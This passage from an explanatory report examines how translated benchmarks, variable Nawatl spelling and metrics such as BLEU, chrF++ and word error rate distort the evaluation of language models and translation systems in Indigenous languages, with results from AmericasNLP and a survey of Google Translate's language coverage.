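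Most real translation errors do less damage than this. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) examines tests that DeepL translated from English into other European languages. In one French question, "wrong" in the moral sense became *faux* ("false"). In a Slovene maths problem, feet became metres, which spoiled the calculation. The team used language models to mark such errors, then compared how eight other models did on the English and translated versions of the same items.

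A marked error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6 to 8 points, after controlling for whether the model had solved the English version. GPT-5.2, one of the marking models, marked errors in 63% of the translations, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points. In the worked example, a faulty item lowers that chance by 55 points, so most of the marked errors must have been fairly harmless. The estimate is rough, because the error locations marked by GPT-5.2 matched those marked by professional translators only moderately. It also comes from languages that DeepL handles well. Machine translation into Nawatl is much weaker, so the loss there would probably be larger.

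### When translation makes a test easier

Translation can also raise a score. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on the same items in two translations, one by people and one by a language model. The items came from Belebele, the reading test, and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average accuracy.

| Test | English original | Human translation | Language model's translation |
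|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. In Tamil, the measured gap on Belebele was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the language model's, so more than half of the larger gap depended on which translation was used.

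Du and colleagues suspect that the language model's translation stays closer to the English wording and is easier for other models. If so, scores on it overstate the models' ability in Tamil. But the human translations may contain more mistakes, in which case scores on those understate it. Tamil readers would have to compare the two versions to find out.

*The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), an audit of Chinese tests translated from English, similarly warns that a model may score points by recognising English cues that survive translation. Training on translated text can add to this effect, and *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) cites earlier evidence that it raises scores on translated tests. A model with that advantage might still struggle with text that speakers write for one another.

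A model may also have seen the original test during training. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility for maths problems, many of which come from well-known textbooks and olympiads. Having seen the problems could raise scores in every language, but it probably helps most where the test keeps the original wording. If it adds ten points in English and three in Nawatl, the measured gap grows by seven points even though the model's ability has not changed.

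### AmericasNLI

AmericasNLI is a human translation of part of XNLI into ten Indigenous languages, including Nawatl, Quechua, Guarani and Bribri. As in the African test that Tiwari and colleagues sampled, the answer is "follows", "contradicts" or "neither", so chance is 33.3%. Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021) chose to translate to keep the items parallel with XNLI's 15 languages. Their translators worked from XNLI's Spanish version because translators between Spanish and these languages are easier to find than those who work from English. The items therefore went through two translations, and the second sometimes left Spanish words in place.

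Each language has between 738 and 750 test items, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The team tested a small version of XLM-R. These are some of its scores after it had learned the task in three different ways:

| Language | English examples only | Extra text in the language, then English examples | Examples machine-translated into the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nawatl | 42.6% | 46.2% | 55.3% |
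| Quechua | 37.2% | 61.8% | 59.9% |
| Guarani | 39.5% | 52.4% | 58.9% |
| Bribri | 39.7% | 38.1% | 51.4% |
| Otomí | 37.8% | 37.0% | 36.0% |
| Average of all ten | 38.5% | 43.7% | 49.1% |

The model in the first column averaged 74.2% on the XNLI languages, so the measured gap was about 36 points. Part of that gap was certainly a difference in capability, because extra Quechua text raised the Quechua score by almost 25 points on the same items.

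A small human check supports the same conclusion. An annotator judged 450 of the Bribri items and agreed with the recorded answer on 76% of them, compared with 82% for the same items in English and 72% in Spanish. The Bribri was translated from the Spanish, so it is unlikely to be clearer, and differences of about five points here probably mean little. The best model scored 51% on Bribri, about 25 points below the annotator. The model and the annotator were given different samples of items, but the translation is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't repeat the check in the other nine languages.

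The best scores are also partly due to flaws in the original test. The team trained versions of the model on only the second sentence of each item, which should make the task impossible. With machine-translated training examples, these versions still averaged 44.2%. The model averaged 49.1% when it saw both sentences, so more than two-thirds of its lead over chance didn't require the first sentence. The people who wrote the original English items had left clues to the answers in the second sentences. For instance, if they often used "never" when writing contradictions, a model could learn to associate that word with contradiction, and the clue would still work after translation into Nawatl.

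The language names also don't specify the variety or spelling used. The Otomí items are in a variety from Tlaxcala with fewer than 100 speakers. The team labels the Nawatl variety as Central but also as the Nawatl of the Huasteca, which π-YALLI treats as a separate region. The Nawatl spelling is close to that of Classical Nawatl. Scores on these items are therefore hard to compare with those on the sentence-ranking test.

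### Giriama and Latvian

*LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested more capable models on 500 randomly chosen MMLU questions. A native speaker translated the questions into Giriama, a Bantu language of coastal Kenya with very little digital text. For Latvian, a native speaker corrected a machine translation. The table shows scores for six of the eight models, with no worked examples in the prompt. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 points.

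| Model | English | Latvian | Giriama |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.8% | 88.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 78.2% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 70.7% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 75.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 81.0% | 57.3% | 41.0% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 49.3% | 35.6% |

Unanswerable questions alone could explain o1's 22-point gap only if translation had reduced about a third of the Giriama questions to guesswork. That is a large share, but it is possible, since one person did the translating, nobody measured agreement with a second translator, and Giriama has no established words for many of the technical terms.

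The same reasoning doesn't work for the weaker models. A perfect model would get a quarter of the guesswork questions right, so o1's score of 70.8% means that guesswork questions make up at most about 39% of the test. Even if they make up that much and Mistral Large answers them all correctly in English, it should score about 80 − 39 + 10 = 51% in Giriama, but it scored only 36%. At least 15 points of its 44-point gap must have another cause, most likely a poor command of Giriama.

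Other features of the translation may have helped the models. The Giriama version of a question about old borders keeps the English word *relict*, and options such as "George III" look the same in both languages. The prompt also affected scores. With five worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Pro's Giriama score rose from 51% to 62%, while its English score rose by only one point. The measured gap shrank from 33 points to 24, but the comparison isn't exact because the runs with examples excluded subjects that had few questions.

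Human editing fixed some errors in the Latvian translation, but others remained. One question asks what kind of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to a nursery rhyme. The translation program put the options in the wrong grammatical case, and the editor changed *zils*, "blue", to *zilu* to fit the question. Etori and colleagues report that 6% of the questions still had mistakes, such as "Not wrong, wrong" turning into "Not wrong, Not wrong", and that these widened the gap between English and Latvian by 2%. If they mean percentage points, that is half of o1's four-point gap in Latvian. Translation errors can thus account for much of the small remaining gap when a strong model is tested in a fairly well-supported language.

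### Checking the translations

Human translation does not guarantee quality either. Researchers test translation systems with FLORES+, a collection of English sentences translated into more than 200 languages. It grew out of FLORES-101. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes a fully human process with numerous quality checks. The benchmark's claimed translation quality score is over 90%.

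In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 sentences. A critical error is one that makes the sentence incomprehensible or loses its main point.

| Language | Correct sentences | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70% |
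| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40% |

In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, people are told to organise the houses that blocked the way. A system that translated the English correctly would lose points for not matching that version.

The quality scores aren't strictly comparable with the benchmark's 90%, because its makers didn't publish their formula. Taguchi and colleagues gave three points for a correct sentence, two for a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical one. Under a second formula, which counts errors per word, Asante Twi scored 94% but the other three languages stayed below 90%. Some errors also matter less to readers than others. For example, most of the South Azerbaijani sentences had spelling mistakes, but these were often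 just a missing invisible character that stops two letters from joining.

Some of the problems came from the English source text. Jinghpaw has no accepted term for a "pit stop" in motor racing and no native word for "spring", since the region doesn't have four seasons. These mismatches affect which systems score well. After a translation model was further trained on recorded Jinghpaw stories, its score for translating English into Jinghpaw fell from 36 to 24 on FLORES+, on a scale from 0 to 100, but rose from 43 to 48 on everyday dialogues. A developer who relied on FLORES+ would have rejected the further-trained model, even though it was better at translating everyday conversation.

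With one checker per language, it is hard to tell a bad translation from a strict checker. *PluraMath* shows how much this can matter. Hämmerl and colleagues machine-translated 500 maths problems from an existing benchmark, PolyMath, into 18 languages. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science then checked every problem. These are the numbers they revised in some of the languages:

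| Language | Translated by | Translated from | Problems revised, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Sarvam | English | under 10 |
| Greek | DeepL | English | 27 |
| Amharic | Gemini | English | 126 |
| Upper Sorbian | TartuNLP | German | 379 |
| Polish | DeepL | English | 427 |
| Chuvash | Gemini | Russian | 496 |
| Kazakh | DeepL | Russian | 500 |
| Uzbek | DeepL | English | 500 |

The checkers corrected damaged formulas, wrong mathematical terms, faulty grammar and untranslated words. The team explains the differences mainly by language family and the quality of the available tools. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same program translated the same English problems into Greek and Polish, and Polish has plenty of text and good translation tools. The Polish checker was probably more demanding. When Singh and colleagues had people review machine translations of MMLU, paid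 professionals edited an average of 789 questions per language and volunteers edited 362, which they attribute partly to differences in time and resources. The number of corrections is therefore a poor measure of translation quality.

Checking also turned up wrong answers in PolyMath's original English data. Such mistakes carry over into every translation, and a parallel design can't reveal them because they affect all the languages.

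After the corrections, the 27 models still scored lower in the 18 languages than in four higher-resource ones, by 2.15 points on average and by 4.86 in Chuvash and Amharic. These gaps look small partly because scores were low in every language. GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2% in the four higher-resource languages and 15.7% in the 18, on a scale that gives the hardest problems the most weight. Replies were capped at about 2,000 tokens, and models often reached the limit before finishing.

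Correcting a machine translation saves work only if the draft is usable. Hämmerl and colleagues point out that translators would have to work entirely by hand for many extremely low-resource languages. Most Indigenous languages of the Americas are in this position.

### Questions from somewhere else

An accurately translated question can still test knowledge that speakers of the target language are unlikely to have. The corrected Latvian question about Columbus is grammatical, but it refers to an English rhyme that few Latvian children will have learned.

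Singh and colleagues had at least three people read each of 2,850 MMLU questions and note whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. By majority vote, 792 of the questions (28%) did. Where a question required regional knowledge, the region was North America or Europe 84.9% of the time. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western, 1.3% Latin American and 0.7% Indigenous.

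Leaving out the culturally specific questions would make the test fairer in one respect, but it would also remove most of the humanities questions. The reviewers marked 68% of these as culturally specific, compared with only 2 or 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. The remaining questions would include many terms such as "Pauli exclusion principle", which Etori and colleagues list among the hardest to translate into Giriama.

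Foreign content doesn't necessarily lower a model's score. The models that Singh and colleagues tested did better on the culturally specific questions than on the rest, probably because most of those questions came from the humanities and social sciences, where models tend to do well. In a smaller set with equal numbers of both kinds, the models did worse on the culturally specific ones. A model can correctly answer many questions about American history in Yoruba, and people may mistake its score for a measure of how well it would serve Yoruba speakers.

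The models also changed rank more often on the culturally specific questions, with an average of 5.7 changes per language, compared with 3.4 on the other questions. Some of that difference was bound to occur because the team compared both rankings with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, 72% of which are not culturally specific.

Better evidence comes from comparing translated tests with local ones. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) tested 29 models on machine-translated MMLU questions and on tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The Swedish MMLU ranked the models almost exactly as a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89 and the same top five. For a test about Swedish people and events, τ was only 0.51, which means the two tests ranked about one in four pairs of models in opposite orders.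 The translated score also did not significantly help predict results on that test once model size and Swedish reading score were taken into account.

Local content may not be the only reason, because the test about Sweden was also the only one without answer options. A Norwegian quiz full of local questions still agreed well with translated MMLU, at 0.85. Even so, these results suggest that a translated test is a reasonable substitute for a local one when both cover the same school subjects, but a risky one when the goal is to measure what a model knows about a particular place. Nobody has made this comparison for Nawatl, and the languages in the study all have far more text than Nawatl does.

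### Combining translated and local questions

Supporters of translated tests can fairly reply that separately written tests don't measure a gap between languages, because the whole difference in scores could come from the questions. The Latvian and *PluraMath* projects found that checking by speakers removes many faults from a translation, and the faults that remain may matter little for choosing between models. When Thellmann and colleagues estimated what each model would have scored without translation errors, the ranking barely changed. Translated tests are therefore better at showing which model to use in a language than how far that model falls short of its English performance.

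A benchmark with both local and translated questions lets researchers compare scores on the two. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) contains 500 locally relevant questions in each of 31 languages, including English. People translated the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions in those languages into English. For the best models, scores on local and translated questions could differ by more than 20 points.

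An invented example shows what such a design can separate. The same model answers questions written in Spanish and questions written in Nawatl, each in both languages:

| | Asked in Spanish | Asked in Nawatl |
|---|---|---|
| Written in Spanish | 80% | 50% (translated) |
| Written in Nawatl | 55% (translated) | 35% |

A translated benchmark gives only the first row, where the gap is 30 points. Two separate local tests give only the 80% and the 35%, a gap of 45 points. With all four scores, a researcher can estimate how many points are lost to language, *L*, and to translation, *t*. In the first row, both lower the Nawatl score, so L + t = 30. In the second row, translation lowers the Spanish score instead, so L − t = 20. Adding the two equations gives L = 25, so t = 5. The remaining 20 points of the 45-point gap come from the subject matter of the Nawatl test, which is harder for the model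 in either language.

The calculation assumes that translation lowers scores equally in both directions and that the language of the questions affects scores equally in both sets. Neither assumption is certain, because a translator may write better Spanish than Nawatl, and a model may know about a local festival only from Spanish text. Speakers can test the first assumption by checking both sets of translations, but testing the second would require comparing questions on many subjects.

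## How automatic scores treat long words and variable spelling

A sentence can have dozens of good translations, but researchers usually score a translation system against only one. A person translates each test sentence, and a program measures how much of the system's output overlaps with this reference. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, but in a language with long words and variable spelling, even a good translation may overlap very little with the reference.

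### Matching words and matching characters

BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts shared word sequences. For each length from one to four words, the program finds the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then combines the four shares:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

*B* lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference, and is 1 otherwise. Most papers multiply the result by 100.

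In one set from *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks* (de Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, 2025), the Nawatl references average fewer than seven words. A seven-word sentence contains only four sequences of four words, and if the middle word is wrong, none of the four can match the reference. An English sentence with the same meaning usually has more words, so a single mistake lowers its score less.

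The score chrF counts shared character sequences instead, from one to six characters long. *P* is the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, each averaged over the six lengths. The usual formula counts *R* as twice as important as *P*:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose that the reference is *timitzoncochtiah*, "we make you sleep far away", and a system writes *ticoncochtiah*, "we make him or her sleep far away". Only one part is wrong, *c* in place of *mitz*. As a word match, the output earns nothing. These are the character sequences:

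| Length | In the output | In the reference | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 11 | 5 |

*P* is 0.75 and *R* is 0.58, so chrF is 0.61, or 61 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The variant chrF++ also counts whole words and word pairs, and gives about 52.

Partial credit suits long words, but it doesn't depend on how serious the mistake is. If the system had written *nimitzoncochtiah*, with "I" in place of "we", chrF would be 92, even though that form is ungrammatical because it joins "I" to a plural ending. It scores higher because only one letter is wrong and that letter is at the edge of the word, where few character sequences include it.

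Variable spelling causes a worse problem. Two spellings of "eagle", *cuauhtli* and *kwawtli*, have seven and six pairs of neighbouring letters, but share only *tl* and *li*. If the reference has *cuauhtli*, the correct answer *kwawtli* gets a chrF of 16, while the wrong answer *tochtli* ("rabbit") gets 27 because it follows the reference's spelling conventions.

A computer can store *ë* as a single character or as an *e* followed by a separate mark, and the two look the same on a screen. Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, found that their system wrote Bribri in the first form while the references used the second. Converting the output to the second form raised chrF++ from 11.50 to 17.02 on 50 image captions.

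### Unifying the spelling

Converting between ways of storing *ë* loses nothing, but converting between Nawatl spellings requires decisions about which differences matter. In *A symbolic Perl algorithm for the unification of Nahuatl word spellings*, Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2025) describe roughly 35 replacement rules they wrote with a Nawatl specialist. For example, the rules turn *hu* before a vowel into *w* and most uses of *c* into *k*. Both spellings of "eagle" become *kuawtli*.

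For static embeddings, unifying the spelling raised the word-ranking score in 23 of 25 combinations (five training methods, each with five vector lengths). The best FastText score rose from 0.362 to 0.469, which means about 12 more of the 230 pairs were in the right order. The combinations all share the same 23 reference words, so they aren't independent evidence, but the pattern makes sense for a test that mixes several spellings.

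The effect on the sentence-ranking test is less clear. FastText's score rose from 0.373 to 0.487, a gain of 17 pairs out of 300, but the higher-scoring version also left out four very common words, such as *iwan* ("and"). The team tested the two steps separately only with latent semantic analysis, an older method based on word counts, where unifying the spelling gained one pair and removing the common words gained five more. Some of FastText's improvement may therefore come from removing common words rather than from unifying the spelling.

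The rules also erase real distinctions. Nawatl has long and short vowels, but most writers don't mark the difference. Those who do can distinguish *meetztli*, "moon", from *metztli*, "thigh", but the rules reduce both to *metstli*. They also turn *ahmo* and *ajmo* into *amo* ("not"), which removes a clue to where a text comes from. These losses would matter in a corpus meant for studying varieties or teaching pronunciation.

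A scoring program can apply the rules to temporary copies of the output and the reference. That would give *kwawtli* full marks against *cuauhtli*. But it would also give full marks to a system that switches spelling from one sentence to the next, which readers might find irritating.

### The same problem in speech recognition

Speech recognition has a similar difficulty, because someone must decide how to write down what a speaker said. For *Ihquin tlahtouah in Tetelahtzincocah* (2025), Pugh, Wing and colleagues recorded 3 hours and 24 minutes of Western Sierra Puebla Nawatl, a variety with about 17,100 speakers. A native speaker with no formal schooling in written Nawatl transcribed the recordings in whatever spelling felt most comfortable. The team then made a second version in the spelling of a nearby town, San Miguel Tenango.

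One sentence means "They buy everything far away and expensive":

- Original: *nuchi ki kuhuah huehka, huan patillo*
- Normalised: *nochi quicoah uehca, uan patiyoh*

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference. The original and normalised versions have no words in common, and the original has six words while the normalised version has five. If a system produced the original and the reference was the normalised version, the word error rate would be 6/5, or 120%, even though a native speaker wrote every word of the original. The character error rate, which applies the same formula to characters, would be about 45%.

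The extra word comes from writing the prefix *ki* separately from its verb. The transcriber did this often, so the original transcripts have about 31,000 words and the normalised ones 26,000. Replacing letters can't fix such differences in word boundaries.

Pugh and colleagues tested MMS, a speech model covering more than a thousand languages, before and after training it on three hours of their recordings.

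| Model | Spelling | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS as released | Normalised | 71% | 25% |
| MMS after further training | Normalised | 38% | 12% |
| MMS after further training | Original | 41% | 12% |

MMS had already learned this variety from an audio Bible in the San Miguel Tenango spelling, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the 71%. Some of the errors came from running words together. For example, the model wrote *moprestarouica* for *moprestaroua ica*, which counts as two word errors but only two character errors.

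The last two rows show that the model learned the transcriber's own spelling almost as well as the normalised one. Pugh and colleagues suggest that a system could learn to write in any individual's preferred spelling from a small sample. The scores are somewhat too high, because the same people speak in the training and test recordings and the team reported scores from the training stage that did best on the test. When the team held out one speaker at a time, the word error rate ranged from 31% to 51%.

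### Translation scores at AmericasNLP 2025

In the 2025 AmericasNLP competition, teams translated between Spanish and 13 Indigenous languages. This table shows the number of translated sentence pairs available for training, excluding machine-made ones, and the best chrF++ score in each direction.

| Language | Training pairs | From Spanish | Into Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awajún | 21,964 | 36.8 | 38.4 |
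| Chatino | 2,603 | 36.5 | 35.8 |
| Guarani | 68,218 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Quechua | 131,477 | 32.7 | 37.2 |
| Aymara | 30,862 | 31.2 | 35.6 |
| Wixarika | 11,619 | 28.3 | 26.3 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 31,313 | 25.8 | 47.8 |
| Bribri | 7,508 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| Asháninka | 3,883 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| Wayuunaiki | 59,715 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Nawatl | 18,638 | 22.4 | 26.4 |
| Rarámuri | 16,974 | 16.0 | 19.7 |
| Otomí | 13,901 | 12.8 | 20.8 |

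The number of training pairs does not predict the scores well. Chatino has the fewest pairs and nearly the best score for translation from Spanish, probably because its test sentences come from court proceedings, which repeat many phrases. Wayuunaiki has 23 times as many pairs, largely from sources such as the Bible, a dictionary and the Colombian constitution, but most of its test sentences come from a Jules Verne novel. The Nawatl training text includes colonial-era writing, while the test is in Huasteca Nawatl, so a system could lose points for using older spellings as well as for translating badly.

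Scores in different languages also aren't on a common scale. One system from George Mason University scored higher in Quechua than in Wixarika by chrF++ (32.7 and 26.1) but lower by BLEU (3.7 and 10.0), and neither measure can show which language the system handled better.

The organisers' system scored best in 24 of the 26 language directions. It was a version of Meta's multilingual translation model NLLB-200 that they had trained further on all the languages together. De Gibert and colleagues conclude that translation into Indigenous languages seems to have plateaued. But only three teams took part and the ranking excluded closed models, so the results are weak evidence about what the best available models could do.

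A second task used an even stricter score. Systems had to change a sentence's grammar, for instance from present to past, and any difference from the expected sentence counted as a failure. The best accuracy was 64% in Maya, 44% in Guarani, 41% in Bribri and 17.5% in Western Sierra Puebla Nawatl. The best Nawatl entry was a program of hand-written rules. Every other entry scored below 4% in that language, and five scored zero. The Nawatl items had the longest words and usually required several changes. The score doesn't show how many failures were wrong by only one letter.

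### Which scores agree with speakers

In the third task, teams designed better automatic scores. Bilingual speakers rated translations from Spanish into Guarani, Bribri and Nawatl for meaning and for fluency, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The organisers then compared each automatic score with these ratings on 200 sentences per language. The table gives the resulting Pearson (straight-line) correlations. RaaVa, Tekio and LexiLogic are team names.

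| Score | Main ingredients | Guarani | Bribri | Nawatl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| chrF++ | Characters and words | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| LexiLogic | No description | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| RaaVa 1 | Letters and sounds | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| RaaVa 2 | Letters, sounds and meaning | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| RaaVa 3 and 4 | The same, plus approximate word matches | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
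| RaaVa 5 | The same, with weights learned from ratings | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| RaaVa 6 | Like RaaVa 5, with another learning method for fluency | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Tekio 1 | Word meanings from an adapted language model | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Tekio 2 | Like Tekio 1, with one setting for all languages | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Tekio 3 | COMET design | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
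| Tekio 4 | COMET design, trained slightly differently | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The figures support using chrF++ instead of BLEU, but a correlation of 0.55 means chrF++ accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the Nawatl ratings. In Bribri it accounts for 15%. These figures may overstate how well chrF++ matches the ratings, because the organisers used it to pick some of the best and worst translations for rating.

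RaaVa 5 won because the organisers ranked the entries by Pearson correlation. Its average Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the translations, was 0.603, barely above chrF++'s 0.601, and no entry beat chrF++ on this measure in Nawatl. A score trained on ratings can match the speakers' 1-to-5 scale more closely without ordering the translations any better, and the order is what matters when choosing the better of two translations.

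### Learned scores in unfamiliar languages

COMET is the best-known learned metric, a score that a model produces after training on human ratings. A multilingual language model converts the source sentence, the output and the reference into lists of numbers, and a final layer predicts a rating from them. COMET could solve the spelling problem if the model learned that *cuauhtli* and *kwawtli* mean the same thing, but it can learn this only from text that contains both spellings. Its human ratings also usually come from languages with far more text.

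The Tekio team avoided part of this problem by first training its language model on translated sentences in the competition's languages. Its two COMET-style scores did much better than chrF++ in Guarani and Bribri but slightly worse in Nawatl. None of the entries with a description used COMET without adapting it in this way, so the results don't show that the standard version would work in any of the three languages.

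OLDI, an initiative that collects open language data, says in a 2026 call for new datasets that nobody knows how well existing methods of estimating translation quality work in new languages. The safest approach is to compare a learned metric with chrF++ on speakers' ratings before relying on the learned metric. Two hundred rated sentences are enough to confirm a large advantage, such as RaaVa 5's lead of 0.27 over chrF++ in Bribri, but its lead of 0.08 in Nawatl is only slightly more than one standard error if the two scores' errors are unrelated.

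### Image captions in 2026

The 2026 AmericasNLP competition moved from translation to describing images of Indigenous cultures in Bribri, Guarani, Yucatec Maya, Wixarika and the Nawatl of Orizaba, in central Veracruz. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) reports on 27 systems from eight teams and calls the task largely unsolved. The best captions were understandable but lacked detail and cultural knowledge.

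Under AmericasNLP's published rules, chrF++ ranks all the systems and human judges then rate the top five. The judges can correct the order of those five, but they can't bring back a system that chrF++ ranked too low. Speakers might therefore never have seen the output of a system that wrote good Bribri with the wrong kind of *ë*.

*Team Gators Wins the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task* (Dhawan, 2026) reports that the overall winner came second with the judges in all five languages. The winning system first described each image in Spanish, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate the description, guided by example sentences. Its chrF++ scores on the final test ranged from 17.6 in Wixarika to 25.4 in Nawatl.

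Dhawan and colleagues' Guarani result shows that scores on a development set, the examples a team uses while building a system, can overstate how well the system handles new examples. Their system scored 48.2 on the 50 development captions but only 23.1 on the 101 test captions. They had chosen their settings using the development captions and, for each one, put the other 49 in the prompt as examples. They also attribute about 28 points of the development score to machine-made Guarani sentences. Without those sentences, the system scored about 21 on the development set, close to its test score, so most of the apparent benefit didn't carry over to new images.

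Examples can raise chrF++ by showing a model the style and spelling of the reference captions. In Maya, examples raised the winning team's development score from about 20 to 26. But *From Machine Translation to Image Captioning* (Lara and Raval, 2026) reports that the judges' favourite Maya captions came from GPT-5.5 without any examples.

### How large a gain must be

*Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (January 2026) is an example of how papers often report an improvement. Dhawan, Grant and colleagues used NLLB-200 to translate Spanish image captions into Indigenous languages, added the translations to the training text of another multilingual model, mBART, and scored mBART on development sets of about 1,000 sentences.

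| Language | Human-made text only | With machine-made text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 26.85 | 30.82 | 3.97 |
| Guarani | 42.00 | 44.00 | 2.00 |
| Quechua | 37.12 | 37.83 | 0.71 |

The paper describes these gains as consistent but gives no confidence intervals, repeated training runs or ratings by speakers. For Quechua, the text gives a score of 36.6 and the table gives 37.83, a difference larger than the gain itself. The table's heading labels the scores chrF, while the text labels them chrF++. This affects comparisons with other systems, because the same Quechua output from George Mason University scored 38.0 by chrF and 32.7 by chrF++. The team also corrected stray spaces in the Quechua references before scoring, which is reasonable but makes comparisons with systems scored on the uncorrected references less reliable.

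*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) proposes a Namibian benchmark of 600 English sentences with translations into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related Bantu languages. The headline scores will come from 180 of the sentences, and Küpers warns that differences below about 3 chrF++ points on a test of that size are often indistinguishable from chance.

Researchers can use a paired bootstrap to check a particular difference between two systems. A program draws 180 sentences at random from the 180, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two systems' scores on that sample. It repeats this at least a thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, researchers can't tell from this test which system is better.

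Adjusted for test size, a threshold of 3 points on 180 sentences becomes about 1.3 points on 1,000. The Aymara and Guarani gains are therefore probably more than sampling error, while the Quechua gain could easily be chance. On 50 captions the threshold is almost 6 points, well above the 3 points that the winning captioning team's special Bribri prompt added to the development score. The threshold is less useful for judging the change to the Bribri *ë*, because that correction could hardly make any caption score worse.

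Küpers also plans to have two translators independently translate the same 30 sentences and to publish the chrF++ score between their versions. This would show how high a competent human translator scores against another's reference. If two good translators reach only 50, a system that scores 45 is much closer to human quality than it appears from the score alone.

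## What is known about the tools in use

Most people who use AI in an Indigenous language use a finished product, such as Google Translate or a chatbot, and have no reference translation to compare the result with. Evidence about these products comes mainly from company announcements, token counts, interviews with translators and scattered reports of mistakes. It is fairly good on coverage and cost but poor on how often mistakes cause harm.

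### Which languages the products offer

Google Translate has offered Quechua, Guarani and Aymara since May 2022. They were among 24 new languages that brought its total to 133, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Google Translate Adds 3 South American Indigenous Languages* (2022). For those 24, Google used a method in which a model learns to translate into a language without example translations, as the Google engineer Isaac Caswell explains in *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate* (2024).

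Google Translate added 110 more languages in June 2024. Mexico News Daily's *Indigenous languages including Maya, Zapotec and Nahuatl added to Google Translate* lists Nawatl, Zapotec, Yucatec Maya and Q'eqchi' among them. San Diego Red's *Gabriela Salas the Mexican woman who managed to implement indigenous languages* also lists Mam, and credits the additions to Salas, a Mexican programmer and data scientist. Google Translate added Inuktut, a broad term for the Inuit dialects, in October 2024. Google says Inuktut has over 39,000 speakers in Canada.

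These additions took the total to at least 244 languages. PPC Land's *Google Translate turns 20* gives a total of about 250 in 2026, so Google can have added very few languages since, and few if any more varieties of Nawatl.

Microsoft started earlier with some languages. Its *Translator Community Partners* credits outside partners for help with Querétaro Otomi, Yucatec Maya, Māori and Inuktitut. *Introducing Inuinnaqtun and Romanized Inuktitut!* (2022) announced two more Inuit-language options.

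All of this concerns written text, but people use Nawatl mainly in speech, where coverage is much narrower. Google's live speech translation handles just over 70 languages, according to its *AI Impact Summit 2026*. Google first supported Inuktut only in text. Offline coverage is narrower still, though a village without a reliable connection may need it most. In September 2026, Google added offline live translation to its newer phones, between English and ten other languages. *Google Translate is getting a major offline upgrade* (Schenck, 2026) lists the ten, which include French and Swedish but no language Indigenous to the Americas.

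A chatbot's language coverage is harder to determine because it accepts text in any language, including those its developer has not tested. It may also reply in a different language from the prompt, as often happened with Nawatl prompts in the Inter-American Development Bank's assessment.

### One menu entry for many varieties

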